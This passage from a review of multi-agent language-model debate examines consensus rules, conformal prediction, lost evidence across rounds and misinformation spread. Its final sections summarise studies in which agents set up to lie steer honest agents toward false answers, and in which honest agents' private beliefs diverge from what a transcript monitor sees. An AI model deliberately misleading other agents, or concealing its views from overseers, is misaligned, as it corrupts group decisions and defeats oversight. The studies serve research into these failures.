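Asking agents how sure they are does not easily solve the problem either. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, stated confidence rose between the first and last rounds by 10.5 points out of 100 when the final answer was wrong, and by 5.5 points when it was right. Agents that ended up wrong were still 89 per cent confident on average.

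### Acting only when one answer remains

Wang and colleagues replace the consensus rule with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. It uses the agents' stated probabilities but checks them against questions with known answers:

1. After a round chosen in advance, each agent gives a probability for every possible answer.
2. The program averages these probabilities across agents.
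3. On a set of calibration questions, it records how much probability the group gave to the correct answer.
4. It uses those records to set a cut-off low enough that the correct answer usually passes.
5. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose average probability reaches the cut-off.
6. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person as a shortlist, and if none remains, a person reviews the question from scratch.

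Suppose a fact-checking system should keep the correct verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. On nine calibration claims, the group's average probabilities for the correct verdict were 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The cut-off is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up if necessary and counted down from the highest value, where *n* is the number of calibration claims and *α* is the permitted miss rate. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.30.

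Suppose the five agents in the burglary example all favour *supported*, but their average probabilities are 0.62 for *supported*, 0.32 for *conflicting evidence*, 0.04 for *not enough evidence* and 0.02 for *refuted*. A consensus rule would publish *supported*. The conformal rule would keep both *supported* and *conflicting evidence*, and a person would choose between them. If discussion had raised the average for *supported* to 0.90, only that verdict would remain, and the system would publish the wrong verdict.

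The guarantee comes from counting. If the new claim comes from the same source as the nine calibration claims, and all ten are ranked by the probability the group gave to the correct verdict, the new claim is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places. In eight of those places, its correct verdict reaches the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are badly inflated, although the sets may then have to be larger.

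The guarantee applies to the sets of verdicts, on average over many claims, so the single verdicts on which the system acts may be right less often. Suppose the method leaves one verdict for 50 of 100 claims and several for the other 50. If 35 of the single verdicts are right and 45 of the larger sets contain the right one, the method meets its 80 per cent target, but the system is right on only 70 per cent of the claims it settles alone. The guarantee does not cover a system that checks after every round and stops at the first single verdict. It also requires new claims to resemble the calibration claims, which is doubtful when the news changes.

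Wang and colleagues aimed to keep the correct answer 95 per cent of the time. After the last round, the method left more than one answer for 81.9 per cent of the 586 unanimous errors, and so would have sent them to a person. It would also have sent 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 unanimous correct answers. Overall, 14.6 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. Among those the method wouldn't have sent to a person, about 4 per cent were wrong, but people would have had to review 39 per cent of the unanimous cases.

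When the system instead stopped at the first single answer, it was right in 90.0 to 96.8 per cent of the cases it settled before the last round. This accuracy came from declining more of the hard questions, not from better reasoning by the models. In law the system settled only 6.2 per cent of questions, and the 90.0 per cent accuracy there is based on about 30 questions. In mathematics it did no better than the consensus rule.

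A much simpler rule, acting on the top answer only when its average probability reached 0.95, did almost as well. It flagged 79.4 per cent of the unanimous errors and 26.8 per cent of the correct answers. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and the shortlist, which in the burglary case would bring *conflicting evidence* back to a reader's attention.

### When agents start on opposite sides

Agreement may mean more if the agents begin opposed, because at least one of them has to change its position. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task close to evidence retrieval, in which agents decide whether a passage supports an answer to a question. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B started from the position that the passage was relevant, and another that it was not. If they agreed within two rounds, the system accepted their label. Otherwise, it passed the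 case to people.

The system sent 3.5 per cent of 700 passages to people and labelled the rest with 95.2 per cent accuracy, averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages. A single copy of the model scored 73.9 per cent, and a vote among three crowdworkers scored 93.8 per cent. Agreement was a useful signal here, but Ban and colleagues didn't compare the debate with a vote that used the same number of model calls.

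Ban and colleagues also took 651 cases in which the agents had agreed after one round and had the agents continue to round five. The rate of false agreement was 5.0 per cent after round one, 3.9 after round two, and 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1 after rounds three to five. The researchers conclude that going beyond two rounds risks increasing false agreement. But the rise after round two amounts to seven or eight cases, and the final rate is almost the same as the first. The result is therefore better evidence that long debates are wasteful than that they are harmful.

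### The same answer for different reasons

Even a correct consensus can rest on conflicting reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second explanation is right, but a vote on the recommendation would show only that the three agents agree.

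To measure this, Wang and Yang split each agent's reasoning into steps and used software to compare the steps of agents that chose the same answer. They tested groups of three on about 1,000 medical questions from two collections. After one round of ordinary debate, contradictions between matched steps fell from 10.4 to 3.5 per cent on one collection and from 14.4 to 5.4 per cent on the other. The similarity of the agents' reasoning also fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79 and from 0.80 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical. Wang and Yang call this the "consistency illusion", because the agents contradict each other less but their reasoning is no more alike.

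The evidence for it is mixed. After the debate, 14 to 15 per cent of questions no longer had a majority answer and dropped out of the comparison. If we assume those questions contain as many contradictions as possible, debate no longer reduces contradictions. The overall alignment score also correlated only weakly (0.26) with ratings by medically trained people. Different reasons for the same verdict aren't always a bad sign. Two fact-checkers who reach one verdict from separate, sound documents have a stronger case than two who cite the same document, but this measure would score them lower.

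Wang and Yang's remedy, the Grounded Debate Protocol, changes what agents have to write:

- **Claim**: one specific statement that could turn out to be false.
- **Ground**: a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
- **Stance**: after the first round, whether the agent agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent, and why. Disagreement requires a ground of its own.

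An agent may change its answer only if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning or another agent gives a more convincing reason. This makes it clear why an agent switched, which a vote alone does not.

With the protocol, similarity rose to 0.91 on both collections. Contradictions occurred in 9.8 and 12.7 per cent of cases, more often than after ordinary debate, perhaps because conflicts are easier to spot between specific claims than between vague ones. With Qwen 2.5 72B, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with ordinary debate on both collections. It was 6.0 points lower in a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, though all three differences could be due to chance.

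Models can name the grounds for their answers without checking those grounds. In the burglary example, A would name the press release and E the note in the police table. The others could then see where the two conflict, but the protocol doesn't require any of them to open the table.

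## What happens to the evidence from round to round?

In the burglary example, only agent E has opened the police table, while three of the others rely on the same press release. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, in which the facts that members have in common point to the wrong choice and those supporting the right one are scattered among individuals.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students meet in groups of four to choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In one of the other conditions, each member read only two of A's good points and all four of its bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. Members would therefore tend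 to prefer B at first, even though together they had enough information to see that A was better.

When every member had read all the facts, groups chose candidate A 83 per cent of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the facts were split among members, groups tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured beforehand. Memory tests showed that members' views of the candidates were still one-sided after discussion.

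Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. One is that people argue for the candidate they already prefer and recall the facts that support their choice. The other is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members of a group know comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows.

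Later experiments found the same pattern. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), also found that groups were much less likely to reach the right answer when the facts were split among their members.

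### Do models share what only they know?

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents choose between three evacuation sites. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two sites have shelter ready. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason the tunnel to East Town is unsafe. North Hill is the right answer, but the agents can work that out only by combining these facts, and nobody tells them that they have different information.

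Across 15 models, groups whose facts were split among the agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and Li, Naito and Shirado kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. Groups are therefore unusually likely to fail on these tasks when agents don't share their facts. On three of the tasks, they also tested people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent after discussion, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent.

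The researchers changed the discussion in several ways to find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| A "secretary" agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange one or two facts and an objection, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
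| The program adds all of each agent's facts to its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The models could nearly always use the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share facts worked less well than forcing them to. On the three tasks that people also tried, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 46.7 per cent. More discussion didn't reliably help either: accuracy on the same tasks was 10.8 per cent after 5 rounds, 23.3 after 15 and 13.3 after 20.

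### Why would an agent keep a fact to itself?

An agent may not realise that a fact it holds matters. Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, studied teams of three simulated robots, each controlled by a model that can interpret images. In a kitchen task, the robots had to decide whether a sandwich was safe to serve. Each robot saw one plate and had some information of its own. They talked for ten rounds on a shared message board.

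The teams were right 75 per cent of the time, averaged over five models. Teymoorianfard and colleagues then had two models examine the failures, leaving out those where a robot had misread an image or invented something. In 62 per cent of the remaining failures, a robot never stated a fact that the team needed.

In one run, a robot had information that a man named Bob reacts to cheese made from cow's milk, but its plate held only bread. A second robot had information about which colour of cheese comes from cow's milk, but its plate held a tomato and a sausage. The third had the dangerous cheese but neither piece of information. Each robot judged its own plate safe and voted to serve the sandwich. They spent the rest of the discussion on whether they had all the ingredients.

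This was the usual pattern. The two models agreed on 33 needed facts that no robot had stated. In 27 of those cases, the robot that had the fact had checked it only against its own observations.

Fact-checking is easier for agents when a document directly contradicts the claim, as E's does. If another agent had only the information that the police had changed their definition of burglary that year, it might not mention the change, because the relevance is clear only with the further information that the 30 per cent figure counts burglaries.

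### Tracking facts through a discussion

Agents can also state a fact and then drop it, as E does when it shortens "the table counts only burglaries" to "the figure may not cover everything". Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how often this happens. They used 710 moral disputes from a Reddit forum on which readers had disagreed, and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. For each one:

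1. GPT-5 splits the background into *atomic facts*, short statements that each give one checkable piece of information and make sense on their own.
2. It merges overlapping facts and removes marginal ones. On average, 11.8 facts remain for a dispute and 15.8 for a news story.
3. It marks a fact as *critical* if leaving it out could change how people understand the issue or answer the question. On average, 7.6 facts per dispute and 8.2 per story are critical.
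4. It arranges the facts into four partial views that may overlap. Every fact appears in at least one view, and no view contains them all.
5. Each agent receives one view and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes an opening post that mentions all its facts.
6. Over three rounds, agents read other agents' posts and rewrite their own.
7. After each round, GPT-5 checks every post against the complete list of facts.

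The researchers tried three networks. In the full network, every agent reads every other agent's posts. In the chain, each agent reads only its neighbours' posts. In the tree, each agent reads the posts of the agent above it and up to two agents below it. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that still appeared in at least one post after three rounds.

| Model | Disputes: full | Disputes: tree | Disputes: chain | News: full | News: tree | News: chain |
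|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.9 |

The groups lost between 22 and 73 per cent of the critical facts. The loss depended far more on the model than on the network, and it built up over the rounds. With GPT-4.1 on news in the full network, the agents kept 65.9 per cent of the critical facts after one round, 43.5 after two and 32.2 after three. Meanwhile, the agents' answers became more alike.

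Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 agents rewrite their posts without seeing other agents' posts, to separate the effect of discussion from that of repeated rewriting. On news, these agents lost 19.2 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 67.8 per cent in the full discussion.

Two features of the set-up probably contributed to this difference. After the opening post, an agent sees only its own last post and those of the agents it can read, so a fact that disappears from all the posts is permanently lost. Each new post must also be a single paragraph, and an agent in a discussion has to respond to the others in that paragraph, which leaves less room for its own facts than an agent working alone has. GPT-4.1 lost the most, possibly because it tends to write briefly. When asked to describe news articles, it used 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

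The agents lost these facts even though they were instructed to keep as many as possible. But the figures apply best to systems that carry forward only messages or summaries, as ED2D does with its compressed memory. A system that puts the original documents back into every prompt gives agents a chance to recover facts they dropped.

### What does the retention score measure?

Wan and colleagues score retention with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of facts that two sets share by the number of different facts in the two sets together:

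*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

For the whole group, *X* is every fact that the agents received and *Y* is every fact found in at least one post. GPT-5 can only pick facts from the original list, so *Y* never contains anything outside *X*. The score is therefore the share of facts that survive, as in the table above.

For a single agent, *X* is the set of facts it received and *Y* is the set of facts in its latest post. The score can then fall even if the agent forgets nothing. Suppose two agents receive four facts each:

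| | Own facts kept | Facts taken from others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Agent 1 has gained all of agent 2's facts, and agent 2 has lost half of its own, but they get the same score. This can happen in the study because GPT-5 compares each post with the complete list of facts, not just those given to the agent that wrote it.

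The score would therefore suggest a serious loss even if the agents shared every fact. In the moral disputes, an agent starts with an average of 4.3 of the 7.6 critical facts. If every agent ended up with every critical fact, the average score would be about 0.57 (4.3/7.6). For news, it would be about 0.46.

The paper reports that agent-level retention of critical facts fell by 60.5 to 84.8 per cent, but much of that fall could occur even if no facts were lost. After one round on the disputes, for example, Qwen agents in the full network scored 0.483, although the group still held 95.2 per cent of the critical facts. It would be clearer to report separately what share of its own facts each agent kept and how many it took from others.

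The group-level score has the opposite weakness, because a fact counts as surviving even if only one agent mentions it. However, GPT-5 had instructions not to count a fact that a post only partly supports, so vague wording such as E's "may not cover everything" would probably count as a loss.

### Does the loss lead to wrong answers?

A set of true facts can still mislead if important ones are missing. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the surviving facts with the complete list and decide whether the surviving facts could seriously mislead a reader. When a fact counted as surviving if at least one agent still mentioned it, GPT-5 judged 31.0 per cent of the sets misleading after round one and 64.5 per cent after round three on the disputes. On news, the share rose from 33.9 to 58.4 per cent.

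GPT-5 judged the facts that every agent mentioned to be misleading in about 90 per cent of news stories and 97 per cent of disputes. These rates were just as high after the first round, so we can infer little from them about the effect of longer discussion. The study's human checks did not cover these judgments, and GPT-5 might also call many competent short summaries misleading.

The researchers tested final answers more directly on a sample of at most 100 moral disputes. Almost all people had agreed about these cases, and a single model had judged them correctly from the full story. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2 per cent of them.

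Lost evidence may explain some of those errors, but the test does not control for other causes. The agents began with partial information and assigned answers, some of them wrong. A model may also get a case right once and wrong the next time, just as GPT-4o abandoned many correct exam answers when asked to reconsider without other agents. A fairer comparison would repeat the discussion but show every agent the full story in each round.

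### When is it harmless to drop a fact?

Even people disagree about which facts are critical. Wan and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of facts and asked them to pick the critical one. The annotators' choices matched GPT-5's labels 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The annotators agreed with one another less on this task (0.541) than when identifying which facts a post mentioned (0.789) or what its stance was (0.947).

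The loss doesn't depend on these labels. When all facts are counted, the groups lost even more, between 31 and 83 per cent. But we can't be sure from the labels how much of the loss matters.

Discussions have to leave some things out, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate useful summarising from harmful loss. In the burglary example, dropping the two newspaper reports would do no harm, because they only repeat the press release. A fact-checker should also discard unreliable statements, but this measure would count that as a loss.

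The most dangerous facts to lose are those that limit what another fact means, such as the note that the table counts only burglaries. Specific details seem to disappear first. GPT-5 rated every fact from 1 (very specific) to 5 (very abstract), and the facts that survived averaged 2.73, while those that disappeared averaged 2.33.

One way to test whether a fact matters is to remove it and see whether a fresh judge, given everything else, reaches a different verdict. Removing the note from the police table would probably change the verdict from *conflicting evidence* to *supported*, but the table's publication date could probably be removed without any effect. The test can miss a fact that matters if it appears in two documents, because the judge still has one copy when the other is removed.

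### Do different personalities or models keep more facts?

When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents' answers stayed more varied, but they kept about as many facts as they did without the instruction. Telling them to be open-minded made little difference either. Agents can evidently keep disagreeing while losing the evidence behind their answers.

A group of mixed models did about as well as one would expect from its members. On news, a group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 per cent of the critical facts, while a group of three GPT models kept 35.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that mixing models can slow the loss. But in full networks of a single model, GPT-4.1 kept 32.2 per cent, Gemini 64.8 and Qwen 71.5, an average of 56.2, so the mixed group did worse than Gemini or Qwen alone.

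### How can a system get private facts into the discussion?

The robot study tested a procedure called HUDDLE, which delays voting until the robots have pooled their information:

1. Each robot says what is missing or unclear from where it stands, and the others answer if they can.
2. Each robot reports its private information, then what it sees that bears on it.
3. Each robot marks every condition for going ahead as satisfied, failed or unknown, using only what the team has reported.
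4. The robots discuss these assessments and vote.

An optional last step lets a minority that keeps disagreeing stop the action. In the kitchen setting, the share of failures with an unstated fact fell from 62 to 5 per cent. The largest accuracy gain for any model was 18 percentage points in the kitchen, 38 in a living room, 42 in a bedroom and 17 in a hospital, though each setting had only 12 situations.

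More computation alone does not explain HUDDLE's results. In the kitchen, HUDDLE needed fewer model calls than open discussion. In the bedroom, where robots had to move their cameras to find information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85 per cent with HUDDLE. With the same number of calls, it scored 50 per cent in open discussion, and 67 per cent when open discussion added HUDDLE's rule that robots announce their camera moves before making them.

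The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were nearly perfect in the three household settings even without HUDDLE. In a harder version of the hospital task, HUDDLE still raised their accuracy by 8 and 17 percentage points, or roughly one and two situations out of 12.

When the robots share more information, they also have more to overlook. In the hospital, which contained misleading notes and conflicting records, the robots ignored a stated fact in 55 per cent of failures with HUDDLE, compared with 28 per cent without it.

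A simpler exchange of facts doesn't always work. In the kitchen, the procedure that raised GPT-4.1's score on HiddenBench from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent scored 54 to 71 per cent, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for open discussion. The procedure has each agent share one or two facts relevant to the decision, so a robot may leave out a fact it judges irrelevant.

Babu and colleagues instead use a controller that follows the discussion and decides what to ask for next. If the last message added little, for example, it can ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. On HiddenBench tasks, the best version averaged 83 per cent accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26 per cent when agents simply took turns. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the request that brings in quiet agents.

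That comparison probably overstates the controller's advantage. Before each turn, the system tries out the possible requests and has all the agents update their beliefs after each one, which takes many more model calls than taking turns. The controller's scores are also all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that it ran on only 45 of the 65 tasks, while the scores for taking turns are consistent with all 65.

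### How can agents keep a fact once they have it?

Wan and colleagues suggest a shared evidence ledger, a list of facts that agents consult throughout the discussion, but they didn't test one. The closest test is the forced disclosure in HiddenBench, which shows that agents can reach the right answer when every fact is available from the start. It doesn't test whether a permanent list keeps facts from being lost in later rounds.

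The secretary in the same study kept something like a running record, but it could include only what agents had already said. The robots' message board had the same limit. A list therefore needs a rule for what to add, such as every passage an agent retrieves, whether or not the agent thinks it matters.

Quoting sources word for word would stop "counts only burglaries" from turning into "may not cover everything". The Tribunal and Chen and colleagues' collaborative procedure both use a program to check quotations, but neither experiment isolated how quotations affect a discussion. The rule that agents must name a ground for each claim isn't enough, because an agent can name a document without preserving its content.

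A direct test would run the same debate with and without a list of quotations that every agent sees again in each round, then compare which facts survive and what verdicts the agents reach. The list would have to record where each quotation came from. Otherwise, in the burglary example, the same figure would appear in three entries, one from the press release and two from the newspaper reports, while the police table's note would appear in only one.

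## How far can one misinformed participant mislead the group?

A permanent list of evidence keeps false statements as well as true ones. If the press release in the burglary example had contained an invented figure, Agent A would have repeated it in good faith and might have dropped it after reading the police table. An agent set up to mislead the group would have kept repeating the figure whatever the table showed. Experimenters have tested both cases and found that deliberate misinformation is harder to correct.

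### What a false passage does to a single agent

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied honest agents in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. The researchers built a dataset, MINT, from 1,142 questions of three kinds: factual questions that take several steps to answer, everyday moral judgments, and sentences with a gap to fill using common sense. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a false statement pointing to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. MINT therefore has nine passages per question, or 10,278 in all.

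One question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, and the answer is Cambodia. The model wrote a false statement that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, and that this leads travellers to confuse dialling codes. The model did not name a wrong answer, because it was instructed not to give one outright.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Reading the plain false statement lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant passages, whether true or false, and meaningless filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except in one case where the change was 19 points. The style of the passage made little difference. The agents therefore went wrong because the false content was relevant to the question, not just because extra text distracted them.

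Two models checked whether each passage supported the wrong answer, and the debates used only the 395 questions whose plain false statement passed. On the moral questions, the statements that passed lowered a lone agent's score by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 for those that failed. The debate results therefore apply to unusually effective falsehoods.

### Why debate looks more robust than it is

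Three copies of a model debated each question for three rounds, or up to five if their vote was tied. None, one, two or all three had read the false passage, and nobody told them it might be false. For comparison, Becker and colleagues took a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of copies exposed to the passage. They also tried a rule they call consensus, which takes the answer of the last copy to respond. The table shows the percentage of moral questions that GPT-OSS answered correctly.

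| Agents exposed, out of three | Vote without discussion | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 84.8 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 43.0 | 43.0 |

With the same instructions as in the vote, a single GPT-OSS answer was right 86.3 per cent of the time without the passage and 32.1 per cent with it, a loss of 54 points. Compared with the single answer without the passage, a debate with one exposed agent ended 13 points lower and the vote less than 2 points lower. Debate therefore lost much less accuracy than a single answer given the passage, but more than the vote, in which the agents did not communicate.

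The vote does well because the two unexposed agents outnumber the exposed one. If the three answers were independent, both unexposed agents would be right about 74 per cent of the time. In another 8 per cent of cases, only one of them and the exposed agent would be right. The vote would therefore be right about 82 per cent of the time, close to the 84.8 per cent the researchers measured. Discussion gave the exposed agent a chance to persuade agents that would otherwise have outvoted it.

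The next table shows how many percentage points debate gained or lost against the vote with the same exposure, when the debating agents also voted at the end.

| Model and task | One exposed | Two exposed | Three exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, factual | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Llama, moral | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Llama, common sense | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| GLM, factual | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GLM, moral | −7 | +21 | +24 |
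| GLM, common sense | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-OSS, factual | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| GPT-OSS, moral | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| GPT-OSS, common sense | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one exposed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was worse on the moral questions for all three models. It also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

### When most of the agents have read the falsehood

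When two or three agents had read the passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points when the agents voted after debating and up to 29 when the last speaker decided. The vote does poorly there because most of the voters are misinformed. Even so, a debate among three agents that had all read the passage ended 16 to 45 points below a single answer from an agent that had not.

The exchange of arguments may not have produced this recovery. Debating agents answered several times, and the study had no condition in which exposed agents reconsidered alone. In the vote, exposed agents also read the passage right before answering, while in the debate it was part of their role description, ahead of the discussion. Either the repeated answering or the earlier placement could have weakened the passage's effect.

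A designer using these results to choose between voting and debate would need to know how many agents are misinformed, which is seldom possible. One clue is where the agents got their evidence. If they all searched the same collection, one bad document could easily have reached most of them.

### How the false answer spreads

The misinformed agent was not especially persuasive. Becker and colleagues looked at cases where an unexposed agent disagreed with another agent in round 1, and checked whether it gave that agent's answer in round 2. It adopted the misinformed agent's answer 10 to 32 per cent of the time, and another unexposed agent's answer 26 to 71 per cent of the time. Part of that gap arises because an unexposed agent that disagrees with a peer is usually right.

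But the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often. In round 1, it differed from a given peer in 50 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for an unexposed agent. Suppose a misinformed agent disagrees with its peers 80 times and persuades them in a quarter of those cases, while an unexposed agent disagrees 20 times and persuades them in half. The misinformed agent then causes 20 switches and the unexposed agent causes 10.

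Agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each round (24 to 62 per cent of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17 per cent). This seems to contradict the earlier finding that first speakers have more influence, but the method of counting probably explains some of the difference. When the misinformed agent spoke first, the others read its answer before giving their own. Any agent swayed immediately would have agreed with it in round 1 and so would not have been counted.

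Position matters more directly under the last-speaker rule, because a misinformed agent that speaks last decides the verdict. On the moral questions, with one exposed agent, this rule scored 7 to 13 points lower than voting.

True information can spread in the same way. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a helpful true passage produced about half to four-fifths of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage caused only about a quarter of the loss from giving it to all three. The groups were therefore more open to true information than to false, though the difference was smaller on the factual questions and absent there for GLM.

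### Can a warning or a verifier help?

The simplest remedy in the study was to warn every agent that "any extra information provided to participants may be unreliable or incorrect" and tell them to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. GPT-OSS's accuracy on the moral questions, for example, rose from 42.1 to 56.1 per cent, still far below the 88.6 per cent it reached without the passage. When only one agent had read the passage, the warning helped mainly on the common-sense questions, because on the others the unexposed majority usually led the group to the right answer anyway.

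A warning could also make agents distrust good evidence. With true passages or none, accuracy under voting changed by between −6 and +3 points, and all of those changes could be due to chance. The warning may still do some harm, however. When all three GLM agents read true passages about the factual questions, it lowered accuracy by an estimated 6 points, and the loss could be as large as 15. When the passages were false, the same warning raised accuracy by 11 points. If both estimates were exact, the warning would improve accuracy overall only when more than about 35 per cent of passages were false.

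Fact-checking agents also can't verify every claim from memory. An agent may recall enough to doubt a false statement about calling codes, but it can't verify last year's burglary figures without opening the table.

The researchers also tried a verifier, an extra agent that read the finished discussion and listed claims the question did not support. The debating agents saw this list before giving their final answers and voting. The verifier changed 2 to 25 per cent of the final answers but did not reliably improve them, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM.

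Becker and colleagues suggest that the list came too late, after the agents had stated their solutions. The verifier's instructions may have contributed as much. It was told to list every claim brought in from outside, including correct background knowledge, and it had no documents to check the claims against. We can infer little from this result about a verifier that can open the source.

*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) proposes acting earlier, before the next round begins, by hiding messages that are probably wrong. Whether this helps depends on how well the system identifies the wrong messages. In the burglary case, a filter that treated unusual answers as probably wrong would hide E's caveat and leave the press release visible.

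### What if an agent misleads on purpose?

An honest agent misled by a false passage can recover. On the moral questions, 53 to 64 per cent of the misinformed agents gave the wrong answer in round 1, but only 31 to 47 per cent still did in round 3. Over the same rounds, the share of wrong answers among peers who had not seen the passage rose from 16 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent. An agent set up to mislead never abandons the falsehood and keeps pulling the others towards it.

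In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss factual questions for 16 rounds, using six models. After each round, they privately asked every honest agent for its answer. Without a misleading agent, 0.6 per cent of the honest agents ended with the false answer. With one misleading agent, 44.8 per cent did, and with three, 60.5 per cent did.

Larger groups gave honest agents little protection. On the same questions, 45.6 per cent of honest agents adopted the false answer when they were alone with the misleading agent, compared with 39.3 per cent in groups of ten, and this difference could be due to chance. The agents had no warning and no instructions to check facts, so a fact-checking system might do better.

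Anyone monitoring the discussion transcript would underestimate how far the false answer had spread. With three misleading agents present, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6 per cent of their messages but endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent. This is the reverse of complying in public while disagreeing in private. Agents that still gave the true answer in private openly rejected the false one in only 61.9 per cent of their messages.

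Wan and colleagues tested a malicious agent in their news discussions. They gave one GPT-4.1 agent a false story and the opposite stance from the others, which held true but partial evidence. The falsehood appeared in 58.9 per cent of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4 per cent of the honest agents included it in their own conclusions. When it was introduced early, only 12.6 per cent of final conclusions were free of it. Yet GPT-4.1 working alone recognised all the false stories when it could read the full article.

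The malicious agent also seems to have sped up the loss of true evidence. Groups with a malicious agent kept 19.3 per cent of the critical facts, about 13 percentage points less than GPT-4.1 groups kept on news without one. Wan and colleagues' comparison implies a drop of 27 points, but it appears to use their figure for the moral disputes rather than for news.

Newer models are also vulnerable, at least when the liar holds important evidence. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Each group had to work out where an object had ended up after several moves, when each agent had seen only some of the moves. When every agent was honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs. When an agent that knew the final location lied about it, a majority of the others found it in only 14.2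 per cent. Part of that drop comes from losing that agent's honest report, and part from the lie itself. In about half of the failures, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the group reached no agreement.

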